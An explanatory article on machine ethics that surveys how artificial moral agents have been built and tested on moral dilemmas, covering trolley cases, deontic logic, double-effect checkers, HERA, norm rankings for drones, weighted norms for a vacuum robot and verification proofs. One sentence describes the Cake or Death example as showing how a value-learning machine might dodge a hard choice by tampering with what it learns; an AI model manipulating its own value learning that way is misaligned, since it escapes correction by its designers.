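# Moral dilemmas in machine ethics: how artificial moral agents have been built and tested on forced choices

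## Artificial moral agents and moral dilemmas

Researchers in machine ethics try to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. The field draws on computer science, robotics and moral philosophy, and some researchers prefer the names machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), published when the field was just emerging, distinguished its focus on what machines themselves do from that of computer ethics, an older field that deals with what people do with their computers.

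An artificial moral agent is a program or robot designed to take moral considerations into account in its choices. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for anything. Allen and colleagues deliberately set those questions aside and asked only how to get a machine to behave as though it were a moral agent. They reasoned that perhaps nobody should blame an autonomous system that does harm unknowingly, just as nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, but that this does not help the people harmed. A system meant to keep harm low has to identify the harm its actions might do and choose accordingly.

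Some researchers dislike calling machines "agents". The philosopher Kenneth Himma reserves moral agency for beings that choose freely, deliberate about what they ought to do and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases, and holds that this requires consciousness. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) used "ethical machines" instead in their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, keep the term for any computational agent whose decisions or behaviour towards people and other machines have certain ethical qualities, a definition broad enough to include a chatbot.

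### Moor's four levels

Most of the literature classifies machines by how much ethics is built into them, using a scale that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. The lowest level is ethical-impact agents, machines that merely have morally important effects. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey, which replaced enslaved children in Qatar. Implicit ethical agents, the next level, are designed to avoid unethical outcomes without representing anything moral. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because its programmers wrote accurate transactions, with no representation of honesty in the code. Explicit ethical agents represent moral principles or knowledge and reason from them to a decision, much as a chess program represents the board and works out its next move. Full ethical agents, so far only humans, can also justify their judgements and have consciousness, intentionality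 and free will.

Machine ethics aims at the explicit level of Moor's scale, but the scale is rough. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is disputable whether an autopilot, which the scale classes as an implicit ethical agent, is an agent at all. Systems that learn raise another difficulty, since a network trained on moral judgements may contain no identifiable principle. Tolmeijer and colleagues still counted such systems if they were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables.

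### Writing a theory in, or learning from cases

There are two basic ways to build an explicit ethical agent, which Allen, Smit and Wallach named in a 2005 paper. In a top-down system, the designers pick a moral theory or a set of norms and translate it into something a program can apply. A norm is a rule or requirement about what an agent should or should not do, such as "do not kill" or "keep promises". An early and very simple example of a top-down system is Jeremy, a 2005 program that implements a form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. For each possible action and each person affected, the user enters a rough estimate of the resulting pleasure or displeasure and its likelihood. Jeremy then calculates the net pleasure of each action and recommends the one with the most.

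The main attraction of the approach is that one can see exactly why Jeremy recommends what it does. One can also see how much of the moral judgment the user supplied before the program started. Allen and colleagues raised a deeper worry about putting theories into code. The consequences of an action have no natural end, so a program that had to add them all up would never finish.

A bottom-up system learns from examples instead of being given a theory. In 2006, for example, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. A trained system can give an answer about a case nobody foresaw, which a fixed set of rules often cannot. But it may have learned the wrong pattern from its examples, and it is hard to find out which pattern it learned. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches, and the boundaries between the categories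 are unclear. Tolmeijer and colleagues class Guarini's network as a hybrid, but Zhong, Song and colleagues class it as bottom-up in a later survey, *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025).

Anyone who writes norms into a program must decide what happens when they conflict. If every norm is a hard constraint, which can never be broken, the program has no permitted action when two norms conflict. The alternative is to treat norms as soft constraints. For this approach, researchers in machine ethics borrowed the British philosopher W. D. Ross's concept of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross's duties include keeping one's word, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others and improving oneself.

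In an example from *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's chapter on the psychology of such choices, you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and on the way you see a child collapse in the street. The promise is a real reason to keep walking, but the child's life plainly outweighs it. Ross gives no fixed ranking of duties, because the weight of a duty shifts with the circumstances, so a programmer has to get the weights from another source. The makers of Jeremy wrote a companion program, W.D., that works with Ross's duties. They drew its hypothesis about how the duties relate from intuitions about particular situations, so even this top-down theory relied on cases.

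### What counts as a moral dilemma

In machine ethics, a moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent must choose among a few options, each of which violates a norm in a way that matters. The qualifier "in a way that matters" excludes cases like the coffee date. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that psychologists often call any choice that furthers one moral value at the expense of another a dilemma, and that by this standard the coffee date would absurdly count as one. They reserve the term for choices where there is a strong moral reason against every option and where it is fitting to feel torn. A soldier who leaves injured civilians to die, because stopping would endanger the rest of the unit and break orders, may be sure of having done right and still be in a dilemma.

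Philosophers often use "moral dilemma" in a stricter sense, for a situation in which the agent has obligations that cannot all be met, so that every option is morally wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call these "ultimate" dilemmas. The standard example is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must choose which of her two children will die or lose both. Some philosophers think that Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses. Others think that she does nothing wrong because she does the best she can in terrible circumstances, and some of them doubt that ultimate dilemmas exist. Ross's view is closer to theirs, since normally only one duty remains after the conflicting duties are weighed.

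The distinction affects how we can judge a machine's choices. A case that is a dilemma only in the looser sense may have a right answer, and a program can then be faulted for missing it. In an ultimate dilemma every answer is wrong, so the most we can ask is that the program avoid the worst.

A conflict between duties is fairly easy to state formally. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on training language models to argue about morals, uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A language model extracts a conflict from a work of literature and writes down a description of the situation, P, and two duties. The solver then checks whether P is compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check is a good test of incompatibility, but it doesn't measure how much each duty weighs,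 so the case of the promised coffee and the collapsed child would also pass. It also can't detect a way out of the conflict that P omits.

### The switch and the footbridge

Two cases turn up so often in this literature that they need stating carefully once. In the switch case a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and diverting it onto another track will save them and kill one person there. The philosopher Philippa Foot published the original in 1967, with the driver of the vehicle making the choice; later versions put a bystander at the switch. Foot's subject was the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a sufficiently great good, but not as a means to it. The puzzle was why steering towards the one person seems acceptable when other ways of trading one life for five, such as a judge framing an innocent person to calm a murderous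 mob, seem monstrous. (Foot ended up doubting that double effect was the best explanation, and suggested that a duty not to injure people is simply stricter than a duty to help them.)

In the footbridge case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson added in the 1970s, the only way to save the five is to push one person into the vehicle's path. People who would divert the vehicle tend to be unwilling to push, even though the number of deaths is the same, so their judgement must depend on something else as well. The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. Diverting the vehicle would save the five even if the other track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. On the footbridge, the five are saved only if the vehicle hits the person, so hitting the person is the means of saving them.

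The pair is useful to someone building a machine because it separates mechanisms. A program that only counts deaths has to treat the two cases alike, while one that tracks which harms are means and which are side effects can distinguish them. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane observe that neither case was intended as an ultimate dilemma, and that most philosophers think diverting the vehicle in the switch case is right. The most famous dilemma in the field is therefore an odd example of a dilemma in the strict sense.

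### From driverless trains to driverless cars

Machine ethics used dilemmas before it took up the trolley problem. In 1994 Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren built Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of cases about whether to tell someone the truth and identified the reasons they shared. The trolley problem entered the field with some prominence in 2006, when Allen and colleagues opened their article with it and asked what a computer should do in the driver's place. Driverless trains already ran at airports and were spreading through the metro systems of London, Paris and Copenhagen, and Allen and colleagues argued that situations resembling the switch case become more likely as networks grow more complex. The trains of the day had no means of considering whether it should matter that five railway workers were on one track and a child was on the other.

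The article opens with a trolley problem but spends most of its length on decisions other than a choice between five deaths and one. Its authors ask whether a household robot should hurry to help a stranger if its owner's chores would have to wait, and whether a machine should hand the decision to a human when every option it can find might hurt someone. As an example of a machine decision that already affects people's lives, they describe how one of them had recently had a credit card refused at a petrol station because a computer flagged the purchase as suspicious.

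Work in the following decade was less varied. Researchers adapted the switch case from trains to cars facing unavoidable crashes, most visibly in the Moral Machine, a website that gathered over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), simulated dilemmas were by then the most popular way to evaluate an ethical machine, and the trolley problem was the most popular dilemma. The problem remains influential. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which proposes to teach driverless cars ethics from human feedback, acknowledges in its opening line that Foot never meant the case as an engineering specification, but still treats every imminent collision as some form of it.

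Nallur attributes the trolley case's popularity to an engineering habit. People who build systems want a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule, and dilemmas look neutral and objective. The trolley case is also easy to encode because it has two options with certain outcomes, which can be measured by counting deaths. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that for a system that ranks actions by their results, "utility" in a trolley case usually just means the number of survivors, whereas in ordinary life one would have to define and measure something like well-being. Zhong and colleagues found that many developers of utilitarian systems chose life-or-death examples to avoid ambiguity. These are good reasons to use the case as an illustration, but weaker reasons to think that a system that can handle it will handle anything else. Dennis and colleagues complain that the field adopted the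 philosophers' dilemmas uncritically.

### What researchers have built, and how they checked it

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the related work, and kept only papers that described a system in enough detail to implement it. That left 49 papers and 48 machines. Their classification by moral theory has fifteen deontological entries, which judge acts by rules or duties, and nine consequentialist ones, which judge acts by results. Two more are particularist, which means they assess each case individually and avoid relying on general principles. No system relied purely on virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About a quarter of the papers combined theories, and where the designers ranked them, rules usually came before results. One such arrangement applies the rules first and compares outcomes only when the rules conflict, which amounts to a special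 procedure for dilemmas.

Most of the systems were top-down, and logical reasoning was the most common technology. Only about a tenth relied on learning alone. Roughly a quarter involved a robot, real or simulated. Only 27 percent could process their input automatically. For the others, a person first had to encode the facts, the options or the morally relevant features in a form the program could read. In a dilemma, that preparation is a large part of the problem, because someone has to notice the moral question, decide which norms bear on it, and fix the list of things the agent could do.

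Over half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, which consisted of walking through an example scenario or reporting that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about evenly between proofs and tests. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which helps only if people accept the specification. A test needs a standard of correctness, and they found problems with each standard in use: public opinion once approved of slavery, ethicists disagree even on fundamentals, and the law does not cover most everyday lies.

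Zhong and colleagues, writing five years later, reviewed a representative selection of work rather than attempting a complete count. They examined where each work got its moral guidance, how it reached decisions, and how it was evaluated. Around 70 percent of the work that started from rules or consequences was top-down, and around 80 percent of the work that started from datasets or examples was bottom-up. Nearly half of the top-down papers had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one, generally a comparison with human judgements.

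This is partly progress, but the standard tends to come from the same source as the system. Researchers who start from a principle check whether the program obeys it, and those who start from people's opinions check whether the program agrees with those opinions. A good score then shows that the program was built as intended, but few of these evaluations examine whether the principle or the opinions were any good.

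### Three uses of a dilemma

Much of the confusion about what this research has found comes from running together different things that one can do with a dilemma.

One use of a dilemma is to demonstrate a mechanism. Researchers who have a new way of representing duties or learning values need a case to show how it works, and they often write the case themselves. Of the four dilemmas that Nallur lists as commonly used in the field, at least two came from papers that also presented a technical idea. The Burning Room, in which a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to rescue an object without knowing how much its owner values the object, came from a 2016 paper on reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns from rewards. Cake or Death came from a 2015 paper on machines that are still learning their own values, and was meant to show how such a machine might avoid a hard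 choice by tampering with what it learns. A demonstration succeeds when the program produces the behaviour the researchers wanted. This shows that the program can represent the conflict and reach an answer, but gives no reason to expect a sensible answer to the next case.

Dilemmas can also serve as training data, with or without verdicts. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine to learn models of individual people's preferences, then merged these into one collective preference. *Consistency Is Not Validity* provides no verdicts. It pairs each of its 156 dilemmas with five ethical frameworks, from Kant's ethics to the ethics of care, which yields 780 prompts for a model to argue from. What a system learns from dilemmas depends on which conflicts were included and on who supplied the verdicts, if anyone did.

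The remaining use is to test a finished system. This is the most demanding of the three, because the designers should not have built the system around the test cases, and the standard for judging its answers must be independent of its makers. Published work often does not clearly distinguish testing from demonstration. Nallur writes that if an implementation resolves a dilemma in a particular manner, its authors deem it a successful implementation of ethics. A real test would need agreement on the right resolution, but a good dilemma is more or less a case on which people disagree. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues avoided that problem in ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios for language models, by discarding the scenarios on which their human judges disagreed.

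## Programs that reason about dilemmas by logic, and what has been proved about them

Designers who write an ethical machine's norms as logical formulas can sometimes prove how it will behave before they switch it on. Moral dilemmas are a problem for this approach, because a program that reasons about conflicting duties in the most obvious way can derive a contradiction.

### How a dilemma produces a contradiction

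Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) for "the agent can do A". A dilemma between A and B then amounts to three statements:

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. not C(A and B)

There is no contradiction yet. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on moral dilemmas points out, even "you ought to do A" and "you ought not to do A" don't strictly contradict each other, because the contradictory of the first is "it is not the case that you ought to do A". The trouble comes from two further rules that look harmless:

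4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Philosophers call this agglomeration.
5. If O(A), then C(A). "Ought" implies "can".

Lines 1, 2 and 4 give O(A and B). By line 5, it follows that C(A and B), which line 3 denies.

To avoid the contradiction, some philosophers who believe in dilemmas gave up the rule that ought implies can, while others, including Bernard Williams, gave up agglomeration. Their opponents keep both rules and conclude that genuine dilemmas don't exist. Each of these choices creates a problem for a programmer. For example, a household robot that ought to lock the door and ought to turn off the stove should be able to work out that it ought to do both, and without agglomeration it can't. Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* proposes a compromise that combines two obligations only when the agent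 can fulfil them together.

That repair doesn't block a second derivation in the encyclopedia entry, because the derivation never uses agglomeration. It assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and that whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. If A and B are both obligatory, and doing B means not doing A, then not doing A is obligatory too, so A is both obligatory and forbidden. This argument is harder to escape, according to the entry, since its two rules have a better claim to be true by definition.

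Checking a set of rules for consistency in advance doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Ruth Marcus suggested calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. By this definition, a defence lawyer's duties to keep clients' secrets and to tell the court about a client's perjury are consistent, because the lawyer could obey both in a world without perjury, but they still conflict when a client lies under oath.

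In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that derives one can also derive that it ought to do anything at all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call this "normative explosion" and observe that every formal way of blocking it weakens some principle that seemed self-evident. Most builders therefore leave the conflicting duties as they are and add a procedure for choosing among the options. The program may test each option against a principle made for such cases, rank the norms by how bad it is to break them, or give each norm a numerical weight and minimise the total weight of the violations.

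### Testing each option against a principle

The doctrine of double effect is a natural candidate, since its whole purpose is to say when an act with bad effects is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions that a program can check. An action passes if:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its benefits outweigh its harms by more than a set threshold;
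- the agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one;
- where there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in the situation at all.

The program omits the last condition because checking it would require reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is computationally hard.

The condition about intentions requires a logic that can represent states of mind, which ordinary logic does badly. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. If a program treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, it can substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which blocks such substitutions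 and has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

To test whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program removes from its description of the world every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means; otherwise, it was a side effect.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran this on the switch and footbridge cases, with two people on the main track instead of five, noting that any number above one would do. Each death counted as −1, and the threshold for the net benefit was 0.5. They wrote in an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived an intention to save them from it. In the switch case, the program deleted the person on the side track. The trolley still went down the side track and the two people still lived, so the death was a side effect and switching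 was allowed. In the footbridge case, the program deleted the person who would be pushed. Nothing then stopped the trolley and the two people died, so the push failed the condition about means, the only one it did not pass. The checks took little more than a second.

This is an advance on counting deaths, because the program derives the usual pair of verdicts from an explicit principle and can identify the condition that made the difference. But philosophers use these two cases most often to illustrate the doctrine, so a faithful formalisation would be expected to get them right. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the deletion test becomes unreliable when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects, since deleting one removes the other. Their program also cannot handle uncertainty.

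The doctrine doesn't fit every common judgement either. The experiments they drew on included a trolley case in which most people accept switching the trolley even though the harm serves as a means. A looser principle, the doctrine of triple effect, permits such an act if the agent doesn't intend the harm.

Checking whether someone else's system complies with the doctrine requires access to that system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two driverless cars. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the doctrine. A checker therefore cannot verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. The checker could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer. Intentions are hard to check in a trained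 neural network, which need not contain anything that its makers can identify as an intention.

Researchers have since used the same logic to model other parts of ethics. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports models of weakness of will and virtue ethics as well as double effect, and sketches an algorithm to help automate the proofs.

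### One causal model, several principles

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots, separates the description of a case from the principle used to judge it. *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas of Social Robots* (Bentzen, 2016) laid the groundwork by reducing the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) then added other principles that use the same kind of model.

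To describe a case, a programmer lists the possible actions and their consequences, and writes an equation for what causes each consequence. The programmer also gives each consequence a number for how good or bad it is, and specifies what the agent intends by each action. In the switch case, under one equation, the one person dies if the agent throws the switch, and under another, the five die if it doesn't. The one death is worth −1 and the five deaths −5, and avoiding them is worth +1 and +5.

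HERA can then judge the options in this model by three principles. The utilitarian principle permits the option with the highest total. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent must throw it. The Pareto principle, named after a concept from economics, forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It permits both options in the switch case, because either way someone dies who would otherwise have lived. The third principle, double effect, has much the same conditions as before, but HERA uses a different test for whether a harm is a means to a good. It counts one event as the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, and it forbids an option if a bad consequence causes a good one.

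Lindner and colleagues applied the three principles to the switch case and two other dilemmas. In the boat case, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. In the lying case, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the person overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
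|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |

Double effect does not apply to refraining because refraining, as Lindner and colleagues model it, has no direct consequences. It forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief, which is worth −1, is the means to his good health, which is worth +5. HERA permits throwing the biggest person off the boat because that person would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's definition the throwing didn't cause the death. This verdict is more surprising, since throwing someone into the sea looks like using them as a means. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but did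 not use them. The verdict therefore depends on the definition of causation as well as on the moral principle.

They give several reasons for equipping a robot with more than one principle. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, and a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict. There is some evidence that people find dilemmas harder when such principles conflict. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues noted that the utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts on the switch case but the same verdict on the boat case, where the person who dies would have died anyway. They predicted that people would find dilemmas like the switch case harder, and the difficulty ratings they collected supported this.

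HERA can also represent doubt about what is good. Lindner and colleagues applied it to Cake or Death, in which a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people but doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths. The robot starts with four equally likely models, in which cakes, deaths, both or neither are good. When it sees someone praise a cake, it raises the probability of the models in which cakes are good. This doesn't change its choice under the utilitarian principle, because three deaths count for more than a cake in every model, so only the value of deaths matters. Its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8 only after it sees someone punish a killing. The arithmetic is sound, but the robot still assigns a 0.2 probability to killing three people being permissible, a result that depends heavily on its starting assumptions.

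### Ranking violations

A designer can rank the norms instead of relying on a principle like double effect. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), did this for a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. The program normally follows plans that its programmers wrote in advance to comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of a highway code. It reasons about ethics only when none of these plans applies, or when it has tried one that isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical principles it might violate.

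The agent chooses between the plans using what Dennis and colleagues call an ethical policy, a ranking of principles by how bad it is to violate them. In their general example, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Each phase of a flight has its own more concrete version. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations of that rank, and if the numbers are equal too, it compares the plans at the next rank down.

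In one scenario, developed with the help of a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. The principles, from least to most serious, are not to damage the aircraft (1), not to hit airport hardware (2), not to hit people (3) and not to hit a manned aircraft (4). The planner offers three plans:

- turn left, which risks damaging the aircraft and hitting the runway lights (1 and 2);
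- turn right, which risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (1 and 3);
- carry straight on, which risks hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway (4).

The agent turns left, although going straight would violate only one principle. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land among power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. Landing among the power lines or on the road risks damaging critical infrastructure, the worst violation in either plan. The agent chooses the road because landing among the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground, the next most serious violation.

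Ross rejected fixed rankings of duties, but Dennis and colleagues do not try to rank duties for the whole of life, and a ranking for one phase of one aircraft's flight is much easier to defend. Still, their policy records only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. If "do not hit people" is a single principle, a plan that endangers one person and a plan that endangers five count as equally unethical. The agent would then be indifferent in the switch case, unless a programmer had listed each person separately.

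A tie between two plans may be the right result when a single norm conflicts with itself, as in Sophie's choice, where the duty to save a child applies equally to both children. Philosophers who deny that Sophie faces an ultimate dilemma tend to say that her duty is to save one child or the other, which is what a tie means.

The main advantage of the ranking is that Dennis and colleagues could verify it. They used model checking, in which one program works through every state that another program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. They tested a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The remaining plans are to turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it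 covered every order in which the agent might try these plans. Whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, all the plans it had not yet tried violated something at least as serious. Each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to check and involved 54 states.

A longer version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), states more carefully that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs may be wrong, and the agent can choose only from the plans the planner supplies. The 2013 prototype had no general planner, and the researchers had written the plans and their ethical labels by hand for each scenario.

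### Weighing violations

Unlike a ranking of norms, weights can allow for the possibility that a small risk of something terrible is worth taking to avoid a certain but lesser harm. Kasenberg and Scheutz combined weighted norms with a standard method of planning under uncertainty and tried the combination on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot.

They wrote the norms in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot has up to four norms. It should always keep every room clean (weight 1), never talk to people who are talking (weight 5), never get damaged (weight 200) and never injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000).

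A Markov decision process models the robot's world. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. A planner uses this model to find a policy, a rule that specifies the robot's action in every state. If the norms conflict, every policy has a zero chance of satisfying them all, so a planner that looks for the policy most likely to satisfy them all has no basis for preferring one to another.

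Kasenberg and Scheutz solved this by letting the robot temporarily suspend norms. Software translates each norm into an automaton, a simple device that tracks whether the sequence of events complies with the norm. At each time step, the robot chooses a physical action and which norms, if any, to suspend. Suspending a norm stops its automaton for that step and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step of delay multiplies the penalty by 0.99, so later suspensions count slightly less. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so the robot breaks the least important norms for the shortest time.

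The robot faces a conflict even in its ordinary work, because it can't keep every room clean while a human keeps making messes and its battery runs down. It vacuums for as long as it can, then suspends the cleaning norm to recharge. In another scenario, it finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three time steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waits.

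Vacuuming up broken glass would damage the robot, but leaving it there could injure the human, who has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for a single step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it up is 200, so the robot damages itself to protect the human.

In the last scenario the glass is still there, but the robot can warn the human, who is talking on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, after which there is an 80 percent chance that the call is still going on, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the human knows about the glass, it is no longer dangerous, and the robot can leave it on the floor. The discounted cost of never cleaning that room again is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96, which is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never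 cleans up the glass.

Kasenberg and Scheutz regard the behaviour in all four scenarios as reasonable. Most people would agree about the interruption, but the robot's decision to abandon the glass depends on the discount factor, a number that has little to do with morality. If it were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the same sum would come to about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The weights also matter. Damage to the robot has a weight of 200 and injury to a person a weight of 40,000, so the robot would accept a risk of injury below about 1 in 200 to spare itself the damage. A designer who picks these weights is choosing that trade-off, perhaps without noticing, and it may or may not be the right one.

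The method also has practical limits. It assumes that the robot knows all the probabilities in its world, and people have to supply both the norms and the weights. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, so the method is impractical for even a moderately large set.

### Conflicts between stakeholders

All of these systems assume that someone has settled which norms the machine should follow. An architecture called Jiminy is designed for conflicts between the parties who supply the norms. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should deal with the matter. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy, and under the law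 the home should call the police.

Jiminy treats each position as an argument and records which arguments attack which others. It then looks for sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside. In the example there are two such sets, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the program compares the values behind the arguments, using an ordering that puts legality first. Even with this ordering, one method of comparing sets of values favours calling the police, while another leaves the two sets of arguments tied. Liao and colleagues take the ordering of values as given and name the choice of ordering as a challenge for future research.

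*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuller version that relies less on a fixed ordering. The program first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If not, it pools their norms, since one party's knowledge may resolve a conflict between the others. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in the context. The designers reject both majority voting and always putting the law first. One advantage is that the program can explain its recommendation by showing which arguments defeated which. But somebody still has to write the priority rules, and those rules decide the hardest conflicts.

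### What the proofs establish, and what they leave open

Readers can easily read too much into a theorem about an ethical machine. One example comes from work on the consequence engine, a simulator inside a robot that predicts what each possible next action would do to the robot and to others. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt one as a program that they could model-check. They placed a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square to head someone off.

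They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because people did fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot. But they did prove that a human never fell in if the robot believed that human was in danger and had a safe path to them.

The researchers had not expected the theorem to hold for both humans, because if both were in danger at once, the robot should have had to choose between them and leave one at risk. The theorem held partly because this choice never arose in the model. The robot always began by moving to a far corner of the grid, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole was between the robot and the second human. The theorem also did not guarantee rescue, since a further calculation showed that the first human never fell into the hole but the second fell in with a probability of about 72 percent.

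They also tested the consequence engine without the grid, by giving it four abstract actions with every possible combination of predicted outcomes. They proved that it chose an action that would put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too. This confirms that the program follows its priorities whatever the simulator predicts, but not that those predictions are correct. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can't avoid an action that leads to a situation with no good options.

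Looking back on more than a decade of this work in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish the question of whether a program correctly implements its ethical theory from the question of whether it has the right ethical rules. Most of the proofs above answer the first question. For example, they describe a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They and their colleagues verified that the robot violates the third law only when every other plan violates the first or second. They used Asimov's laws as a test case "despite their obvious shortcomings", and the proof would be equally valid if the laws were in the wrong order.

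Dennis and Fisher argue that asking the people affected to read and approve the rules is not enough to answer the second question. Their evidence is a mistake they made when they used Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, to build a smart home that was supposed to obey the principle of double effect. Their model included a fire at night. If the house turns on the lights, people can see, and if they can see when the house tells them to evacuate, they leave and are safe. The model assigned +10 to safety and −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity.

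The house would not evacuate. The model treated having the lights on as both a bad consequence and a necessary step towards getting everyone out. Evacuating would therefore have used a harm as a means to a good end, which double effect forbids however small the harm. The program correctly applied the chosen principle. Every line of the model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, which would make the harm a side effect and allow the house to evacuate.

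A programmer could use the same method in the footbridge case, writing that the pushed person's body stops the trolley and listing the person's death as a separate consequence of the collision. The death would then be a side effect too, and HERA's version of double effect would permit the push, the most famous example of a forbidden means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test would still forbid it, because the test removes the person along with the death. Whether a program forbids the push can therefore depend on how the programmer divided the event into variables, and a proof about the program cannot show whether that division is correct.

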